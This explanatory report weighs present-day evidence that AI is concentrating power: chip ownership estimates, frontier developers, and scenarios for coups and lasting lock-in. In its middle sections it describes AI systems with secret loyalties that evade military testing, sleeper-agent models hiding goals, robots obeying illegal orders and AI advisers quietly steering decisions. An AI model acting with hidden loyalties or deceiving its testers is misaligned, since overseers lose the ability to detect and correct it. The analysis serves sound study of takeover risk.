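# Present-day signs that AI is concentrating power, and what they show about lock-in

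## What is being looked for, and when an observation counts as evidence

Power concentrates when fewer people or organisations hold a growing share of the ability to make and enforce decisions, and the checks on them weaken. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will carry this process further than any earlier technology has, because AI systems may one day do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers and large companies have always needed. The outcome they fear most is lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes stable for a very long time and the people living under it can hardly reverse it. Since nobody can observe AI-driven lock-in today, one has to look at who owns the chips that AI runs on, who controls the companies that build it and what governments do with it, and then ask how much those facts bear on the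 fear of lock-in.

Power is already unequal, so a claim that AI is concentrating it is a claim about change from the current baseline. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men have a combined wealth of over $1 trillion. Hadshar also points out that much power is still spread out. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than about a quarter of world income, and no company earns even 1%.

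### Economic concentration, political concentration and lock-in

Economic concentration means that a few firms sell most of a product, or own most of what it takes to make it. Political concentration means that a few people rule and that courts, elections, legislatures and rivals can do little to stop them. Lock-in means that an arrangement, whatever it is, lasts and resists attempts to undo it. One often exists without the others.

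The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, yet Taiwan is a democracy in which governing parties lose elections. Dominant firms can also lose their dominance. Standard Oil controlled most American oil refining for decades, until the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up in 1911. Political power can be extremely concentrated and still end with its holder. Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator from 1939 until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections in 1977. A political rule can also last without putting a small group in charge of the country. The US Constitution gives every state the same number of senators, and its amendment clause forbids taking that equality from a state without the state's consent, which is about as locked in as a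 political rule gets.

Some writing on AI treats these conditions as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, describes the present concentration of AI infrastructure as "nearly impossible to reverse once established". That may turn out to be true, but showing it would take evidence beyond market share. By contrast, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. They give the example of handing decisions over to AI systems, which is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to switch to and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To show that the handover is permanent, one would have to show that no realistic way to reverse it remains.

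Stead and Hobbs build the same requirement into their definition. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven power concentration is a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Most of the numbers people cite about AI today, such as chip sales, concern only the acquisition of power.

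The last part of the definition corresponds to lock-in, and Stead and Hobbs explain it through what has undone concentrated power in the past. Heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials who could turn on them. Ordinary people have had bargaining power because somebody needed their labour. Rival countries and companies have caught up, and leaders have died. AI could weaken each of these checks, for example if loyal AI systems replaced the officials, or if values built into AI systems persisted after the people who chose them had died. A society might also come to depend on AI systems so heavily that it could not do without them. This is a high bar. Hadshar sets a similarly high one, under which even a successful seizure of a whole government would not amount to full concentration, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

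Economic power also may not translate into political power. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between ideological, economic, military and political power. People can convert one kind into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the conversion is often poor. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become very rich or famous. An AI company's revenue is therefore evidence about political power only if there are signs that the company is turning money into influence over decisions, or good reason to expect it to.

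### Compute, developers, hyperscalers and open-weight models

Compute is the processing capacity that people use to develop and run AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term a little more broadly, to include software and data centres as well as chips. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and again each time somebody uses the finished model. Compute interests people who study power because it is physical, so an owner can refuse access to it and outsiders can at least try to count it.

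A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* tracks five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), however, finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI" and lists several competing usages, including the view that the term is hype. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

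The choice of definition affects what one finds. Under a fixed threshold like California's, the number of frontier developers can grow as computing gets cheaper. Under a relative definition, only companies near the top qualify, and so the group tends to stay small whatever happens in the market. Someone who reports that only a handful of companies are at the frontier has, in part, reported a definition. (California's law leans both ways, since it also tells a state department to review the threshold every year from 2027 and recommend changes that keep it at the frontier.)

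Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies. The research group Epoch AI uses the word for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes for Oracle. It estimates that at the end of 2025 these five owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks. They rent some of it to customers and use the rest for their own AI laboratories and for products such as search and advertising. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer, while OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers that rent nearly all the compute they use. The companies at the top of a ranking therefore depend on whether it measures compute owned or compute used.

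Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for download, are one of the clearer forces against concentration, because the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts them at the centre of the debate on openness because anyone who has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. However, the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* notes that running a model for many users still takes chips and data centres, which few companies supply.

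The signals can be grouped by how people gather them. Analysts estimate chip stocks from company disclosures, and economists follow prices, market entry and market shares. Testers measure how far the best models lead. Some researchers try to isolate the effect of AI surveillance on a ruler's hold on power, while others rate countries or document single cases. Company filings show who can vote out a board, and contracts, government orders and court rulings show who yielded to whom. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to combine several dimensions of power into one indicator, but it is still mainly a concept, so for now each group of signals has to be weighed separately.

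### "Consistent with" and "evidence for"

A fact can be consistent with a hypothesis without being evidence for it. It is evidence only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the hypothesis is false. Heuer (1999) explains how intelligence analysts can avoid confusing the two in "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses", a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts tend to pick a favourite explanation, find many facts that fit it, and stop without noticing that most of those facts fit the other explanations equally well. Heuer compares such facts to a high temperature, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness the patient has.

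Bayes' rule puts numbers on the idea. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false; a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a text on forensic science, gives the form that matters here:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and an observation E:

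$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose an older person comes to a hospital emergency department with a cough, the most common respiratory symptom of influenza. *Predictors of influenza among older adults in the emergency department* reports a cough in 94% of patients with influenza and 56% of patients without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.94 divided by 0.56, or about 1.7. The study's figures imply that roughly 12 in 100 patients had influenza, which gives prior odds of about 0.13. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 0.22, so the cough raises the probability of influenza from about 12% to about 18%.

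A missing cough is much stronger evidence against influenza than a cough is for it. 6% of people with influenza have no cough, compared with 44% of people without it. That ratio of about 0.14 lowers the patient's probability of influenza from 12% to around 2%.

The strength of a sign also depends on the rival explanations. *Prevalence and associated factors of influenza A virus infection*, a study in Gondar, Ethiopia, included only patients who already had an acute respiratory infection. Among them, the link between cough and influenza A was not statistically significant, quite possibly because the other infections also cause coughing. When a sign is about equally probable under every remaining explanation, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so observing the sign barely changes the odds.

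Heuer illustrates this with the question of whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using a table of invented evidence. He gives no weight to a public statement by Saddam Hussein, because Saddam might say the same thing whatever he intended. He does give weight to more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents, since these are more likely if Iraq is preparing an attack. The broadcasts are a discriminating observation, which in this report means one that is much more probable under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

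Facts that every hypothesis predicts equally well don't favor any of them, however many there are. Several facts with likelihood ratios slightly above 1 can together provide stronger evidence, but only if each adds new information. The emergency-department study recorded cough twice, once from patients' reports and once from their medical charts, so multiplying in a separate ratio for each would count much of the same evidence twice.

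Even a high ratio may leave a hypothesis improbable. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a disease that affects one person in 15,000. A sign in the eyes appears in 70% of people with the disease and 7% of everyone else. The ratio is 10, but a person with the sign has only about one chance in 1,500 of having the disease. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about the conclusion because they started from different priors, as often happens in arguments about lock-in.

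The same arithmetic applies when a sign is absent. *Clinical prediction rules combining signs, symptoms and epidemiological context*, a study of primary-care patients with influenza-like illness, reports that the absence of cough and fever lowers the probability of influenza from 25% to 7% outside an epidemic, and from 62% to 27% during one. In both cases the missing symptoms multiply the odds of influenza by about 0.23, although the probabilities fall by different amounts.

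*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to ask what they should be seeing if each hypothesis were true. An expected sign may be missing because the event has not happened, but also because it is hard to observe, someone is hiding it, or nobody has looked. A missing sign counts heavily against a hypothesis only when it would probably have appeared by now if the hypothesis were true. A competent conspiracy would leave few signs, so finding none is only weak evidence against one. The measles rash appears some days after the fever, so clear skin on the first day is not evidence against measles. Similarly, if a lock-in scenario predicts a sign only years from now, its absence today is not evidence against that scenario.

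## Theory: what lock-in scenarios predict we should see first

In the main lock-in scenarios, AI systems replace the people whose cooperation rulers need, which lets a small group take power with little help and keep it against the wishes of almost everyone else. The scenarios differ in how the group takes power, and therefore in what outsiders could notice beforehand. The most useful signs are those that would be improbable if AI were just another expensive industry or another slowly spreading technology.

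### Seizing power

The most detailed scenarios come from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Three conditions would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

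A loyal workforce matters because human soldiers can refuse orders. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival country. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, has a legitimate reason to ask that the robots follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. Later he gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated either, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country when they could keep other units from intervening.

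Much of this would be visible in advance. Armies have to buy their robots from suppliers, and a president who wants AI systems throughout the government to put his directives first will probably have to argue for it in public. Early signs could include autonomous weapons that replace soldiers rather than assist them, as earlier ones did, and command rules that let one person control many of these weapons. Another could be AI replacing officials whose job is to restrain the government, such as the staff of an electoral commission.

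Secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve one person or group, are much harder to see. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, the head of an AI company has already replaced the engineers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, including the systems that the military eventually buys. The military may test these carefully and still find nothing, because the tampering happened long before the purchase and the systems try to pass the tests. Davidson and colleagues cite existing "sleeper agents", AI systems that researchers trained to hide a goal until they could act on it, as a sign that the idea is more than speculation.

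An AI's secret loyalty produces no sign if it works as intended, so an observer has to look for conditions that would let someone create one. AI systems might be doing most of a company's research with few people checking it, or outside auditors might lack access to the training data and the model's internals. A plotter would also benefit if the military depended on a single developer, and if only that developer had the expertise to inspect its systems.

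Exclusive access means that a few people use a highly capable AI system while others are shut out. Davidson and colleagues expect it to develop both between companies and inside them. Between companies, rising costs drive out smaller developers, and a government may merge the remaining ones for the sake of security. Inside a company, managers restrict dangerous capabilities to a few staff but exempt the chief executive, and AI systems replace the researchers who used to need access. (Who could overrule a chief executive in practice depends on the company's governing documents.)

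If AI progress speeds up, the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones can grow even when the release delay stays the same. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, the public would go from three months behind to two and a half years behind, measured at today's pace. An observer who tracked only the release delay could miss this change, and would also need to know how quickly the internal models were improving.

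According to the report, the risk is much higher if a single project leads, but it remains serious with several, because an executive or official in any of them could misuse their position. Continued competition would therefore count against the scenario without ruling it out.

The three conditions open four routes to a military coup. Robots may obey the wrong person, or they may be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also take over the army's robots. These three routes require an army that already relies on autonomous systems. In the fourth, someone with exclusive access to AI could secretly build a new force, using AI to design weapons and robots to manufacture them. Raising a private army today takes so many people and so much time that the authorities would notice, but automated factories could remove that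 warning. A sudden build-up of robot factories under one owner would be a sign, though a successful business might expand in the same way.

AI could also help with older methods of taking power. The report counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without advanced AI, and elected leaders have weakened courts and legislatures from within. AI would make it easier to watch opponents and prosecute them selectively. But governments did both before AI, so seeing them do so again is weak evidence that one of the newer scenarios is under way.

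### Economic dominance and control of information

Coups are one of several routes to concentrated power in Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours. A group might also become so rich that it could ignore existing institutions, or it might interfere with what other people know so that they fail to organise against it. Hadshar expects these routes to reinforce one another, and illustrates this with a fictional story.

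In one lock-in scenario, an American company, Apex AI, builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government, afraid of losing to China, merges American AI development into a secret project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the compute behind American AI systems under one company, but the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their AI systems already steer its decisions.

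The early signs of this scenario are economic, and because it involves no coup, someone watching only for coups would miss it. Workers receive a smaller share of income as AI replaces them, and the government comes to rely on AI companies for its revenue. At present, a government that lets its citizens grow poor and sick loses tax revenue. Hadshar worries that this self-interested reason to look after voters would disappear. Davidson and colleagues compare the result to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable to their citizens.

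At the extreme, one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with 10% of the world economy and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would have half the world economy after about nine and a half years and 99% after about 29. Sustaining that gap for decades would be hard, and Hadshar calls this route speculative and notes many complications. A large revenue lead lasting a year or two falls far short of this scenario, since young companies often grow very fast and then stop.

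AI could interfere with what people know without anyone intending it. An AI adviser might favour the company that built it because nobody thought carefully about how its training would skew it. Companies might publish less about their systems to protect trade secrets, and events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Early signs would include officials, journalists and voters relying on AI advisers from the same one or two companies, tests showing that the advice favours those companies, and less disclosure about what the newest models can do. Hadshar admits that this part of the argument is the least studied, and I give the least weight to predictions drawn from it.

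### What could make a regime last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines whether a group that took power in one of these ways could keep it. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could build an institution that pursued almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not forecast that anyone will do this.

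The founders of an institution usually leave a text, and later readers disagree about what it means. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a modern technology. With AGI, the founders could leave an AI mind that had studied their views in detail and could answer questions about new cases. Error correction would protect it from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a probability $p$ of random damage, the probability that at least two of three copies are wrong is

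$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If each copy has a 1% chance of damage, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

Stored values have no effect unless someone acts on them, and human staff have their own ambitions. AI staff might have none, and their makers could test them in thousands of simulated crises before trusting them. Their values might still drift as they learned, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting hard decisions to a fresh copy of the original system, or to many copies that vote. Because software does not age, such staff would also remove the need for mortal successors. It is unclear how much this matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest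 source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, apparently because most lose power for other reasons.

The institution would also need to be safe from outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance.

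Of these conditions, only error correction is ordinary engineering today. AGI in the sense defined above does not exist, and no institution dominates the world. No one knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably keep to the aims its makers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about this part of their argument and say they cannot rule out every source of drift. They add that if people fail to solve alignment and keep building more capable AI anyway, the likely result is rule by AI systems that nobody controls.

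The first signs of such an institution are hard to predict. Its builders could start with arrangements meant to last a few decades and strengthen them over time, so there might be no single moment when lock-in happens. Some early steps, such as central enforcement of treaties or constant checks on important AI systems, would also appeal to people who want to prevent lock-in. A more telling sign would be a ruler building his own aims into the AI systems that run the state, so that no successor, court or election could change them.

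Karnofsky had argued in a series of essays that this century may be the most important ever because of AI. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that argument and calls his original treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He lists what has kept past rulers from preserving their societies unchanged: death, new generations replacing old ones, governments' limited control over events, natural disasters, and the wish to improve things. Technology could plausibly weaken all of these, but competition between societies is different because a government with complete control at home can still lose a war.

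Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. A lead of a few months in AI might turn into the equivalent of centuries of technological progress, the great powers might divide up space, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. These possibilities are much more speculative than the claim that software does not age. He also thinks lasting competition could itself make the future predictable, if it always favoured the most aggressive and hardest-working beings. In this report, though, continued rivalry between strong states counts as evidence against global lock-in, even if one of those states becomes very stable at home.

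Karnofsky also makes an argument that does not depend on any particular technology. Lock-in has to happen only once, so a society that wants to avoid it must keep avoiding it. If the chance were 1% per century, it would add up to about 63% over 10,000 years. But the chance might fall as people learned to guard against lock-in, and the argument gives no reason to expect visible signs this decade. He says he is far from confident about lock-in, and that most of his case for the century's importance would hold without it.

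### Ordinary concentration in an expensive industry

A much simpler account explains some of the same early signs. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal before the first customer pays anything, and serving one more customer costs comparatively little. If a company spends a fixed amount $F$ on development and $c$ on serving each customer, its average cost with $q$ customers is

$$\frac{F}{q}+c$$

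A hypothetical company that spends $1 billion on development and $20 on each customer has an average cost of $120 per customer if it has 10 million customers, and $30 if it has 100 million. Two such companies that split 100 million customers equally would each have an average cost of $40, so a single company serving all of them could undercut both. Economists call this a natural monopoly, and it can arise without anyone conspiring or seeking political power.

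If this is ordinary market concentration, we should see few developers, expensive entry, mergers, and alliances between developers and the companies that own data centres. We should also see lobbying, since large companies in most industries lobby. Such concentration need not last. New companies could enter if training became cheap or somebody found a better method, and competition authorities might break up the old ones.

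Davidson and colleagues use the same economics to argue that the number of frontier projects will shrink, which is a step in their coup scenario. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) also starts from costs. It argues that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, whereas AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, so the few parties that can afford them might capture all the value these systems create. Both accounts predict fewer developers because of the same costs, so seeing the number fall would hardly help us distinguish between them.

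Ordinary market concentration and lock-in scenarios predict different things about who gets access to AI. A monopolist makes money by selling its product to as many people as will pay, perhaps at a high price, while someone who wants exclusive access has a reason to turn customers away. If a company kept its most valuable capabilities for its leaders when it could sell them safely and at a profit, that would be hard to explain as ordinary concentration. The sale would have to be safe, because a company might also withhold a model that could help people make weapons or break into computers.

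### Slow diffusion and working institutions

In another rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) question whether AI will change society fast enough for any of this. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. In the version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use them, and diffusion, the wider spread of their use. Diffusion may require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be especially slow where mistakes endanger people.

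In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. Legal requirements, for example, still apply when a system's design improves. By their own standards, then, an impressive new model is not evidence against their prediction. Neither is a large number of users, because they care about how long people use AI and what they use it for. A doctor who uses AI to transcribe notes is not necessarily relying on it for diagnoses.

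If this is right, armies and governments will replace people slowly, and there will be time to notice a bad command structure and change it. That would make the scenarios with loyal AI soldiers and officials much less likely in the near future. It is weaker evidence against a secret build-up of weapons by someone with exclusive access, who would not have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) similarly concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that anyone misusing AI can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. They are also confident that people can keep control of AI systems, but that would not rule out a coup, because a coup plotter needs AI systems that obey.

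They would counter misuse with resilience, meaning defences spread across society, such as better computer security in hospitals and power grids. They expect restrictions on access to AI to fail within months, partly because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They warn that governments would respond to each failure by demanding more control, through licences, limits on open models and perhaps restrictions on where researchers may work. Both camps can therefore explain a government takeover of AI development, one as a step towards seizing power and the other as a mistaken policy that outlives its purpose.

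Narayanan and Kapoor write that decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened the US government's ability to act, and they recommend repairing ordinary policymaking. They think that mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and concentration of power are among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology. Their account makes a sudden and complete takeover improbable, but a government could still become gradually more repressive.

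In a related account, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026, Knight First Amendment Institute) compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which help people organise on a large scale by simplifying the world but have often treated some of the people subject to them badly. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to relieve some problems and worsen others as it combines with these older systems. Their account predicts changes in who has power over whom, but in many directions at once.

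The main dispute is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then do the same. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that this will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems that exceed Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of AI's limits. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two teams, the *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth from year to year. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside obstacles would remain even with self-improvement, but accept that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

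Economic statistics may take a long time to settle this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that weak effects on the whole economy are consistent with both slow diffusion and the early part of a "J-curve", in which productivity lags while companies reorganise and then rises quickly.

### The predicted signs

The table orders the signs roughly by when they could appear, from early ones to those that would appear only shortly before lock-in or after it. "Yes" means that an account gives a reason to expect the sign, not just that the two are compatible. Several entries are inferences from an account's logic, since few of these authors made checkable predictions.

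| Sign | Scenario that predicts it | Does ordinary concentration predict it? | Does "normal technology" predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer frontier developers as costs rise | Exclusive access; economic dominance | Yes | No clear prediction |
| More government surveillance with AI | Seizure of power | No clear prediction | Yes, as a risk of ordinary AI use |
| The military relies on one AI developer | Secret loyalties; hacking of military AI | Yes, if one supplier has much lower costs or a better product | No clear prediction |
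| Officials and the public rely on the same few AI advisers | Interference with what people know | Yes | Possibly, but gradually |
| A government merges or takes over frontier projects | Exclusive access | No clear prediction | Possibly, as a result of attempts to restrict access |
| Longer delays between internal use and public release | Exclusive access | Only if delay is profitable or testing takes longer | Possibly, to give defenders time to prepare |
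| AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply | Exclusive access; secret loyalties; economic dominance | No | No, and it would make the account less likely to be right |
| One developer pulls far ahead and stays there | Exclusive access; economic dominance | Partly, since size lowers average costs | No, since others catch up within months |
| Leaders keep capabilities that they could safely sell | Exclusive access | No, since selling is profitable | No |
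| AI companies provide most government revenue | Economic dominance | No | No, at least not soon |
| AI replaces officials who could refuse illegal orders | Loyal workforce | No | No, at least not quickly |
| Autonomous weapons replace soldiers and obey one person | Loyal workforce | No | No, since adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous |
| Auditors find a hidden loyalty in a widely used AI system | Secret loyalties, if the concealment fails | No | No |
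| A ruler's aims are part of AI systems that no successor can change, and no strong rival remains | Lock-in through AGI | No | No |

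## Estimates of chip stocks: who owns and who uses the computing power

Some lock-in scenarios involve one developer pulling far ahead, or a few people using powerful AI that they keep from everyone else. Either would probably take a lot of compute. Companies rarely say how many AI chips they have bought, so the best public figures are estimates, many by Epoch AI. According to these estimates, the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, while the leading developers probably use less than half of it.

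### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The conversion compares how many 8-bit arithmetic operations each chip can perform per second at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip's usefulness also depends on the task, so two fleets of the same size in these units may not be equally good for training a model.

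Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by first working out how many were sold, using chip companies' reported revenue and average prices. It then has to determine who bought them. This is easy for the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, because through 2025 those companies kept the chips and rented out time on them.

Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to trace to their owners because the company has many customers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how that half is split among them. Those estimates mostly date from 2024, so Epoch AI adjusted them for 2025. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% the share of Meta's capital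 spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending much more on AI.

Big customers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

$$\frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

If these buyers make up half the market and get a discount of 5% to 10%, their chip counts rise by about 3% to 6%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about who bought what. For AMD, a smaller chip company, the split among buyers rests largely on one firm's figures for 2024, and the model uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share of the main chips in 2025. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to owners for whom there is no full breakdown, including dozens of smaller cloud companies.

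Timing is another source of error. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months may pass before the chips run in a data centre. The totals therefore include some chips that nobody can use yet, and they exclude Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a range. For Google's own chips, the 90% range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Ranges like this can make rankings look less certain than they are, because some errors shift all the companies' estimates together. If Nvidia sold more chips than the model assumes, all its big customers probably own more than estimated, but their order may not change.

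### Five owners with 71%

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The series ends there because the data for early 2026 were not final. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, a share that had fallen over time.

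An earlier Epoch AI summary of the same dataset put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Some of the difference may be rounding, but the eight-point rise is only about twice as large as the changes between versions of the estimate, so I would trust the estimated share more than its rise.

The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled into the country in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Nvidia sold these chips, so the world total already includes them under other owners. Counting them as Chinese-owned would raise the Chinese share from just over 5% to between about 7% and 13%, and would not change the hyperscalers' 71%. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, but ownership estimates count those chips under the companies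 renting them out.

Ownership would probably be this concentrated if AI were simply an expensive industry, so the 71% share is little evidence for lock-in scenarios over that explanation. There is also some pressure against concentration. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth in its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. It invests in smaller cloud companies so that a few powerful buyers will not dominate its market.

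The figures for the end of 2025 are also getting old. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice what it had shipped in the previous quarter and equal to a tenth of all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025.

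### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's estimates of use count the compute available to a developer for research, for training models and for running them for customers. They exclude compute that the parent company uses for other purposes or rents to others. These figures are for the end of 2025, and the range is a 90% interval. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX bought.

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
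|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements and analysis of two data-centre sites |

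The quality of the evidence varies a lot from row to row. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Converting this into a number of chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI uses, because a megawatt runs about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are the newer GB200s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for a delay before installation. There is a small chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other equipment, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips than estimated.

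Dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices gives a second estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods share few assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that the estimate is about right.

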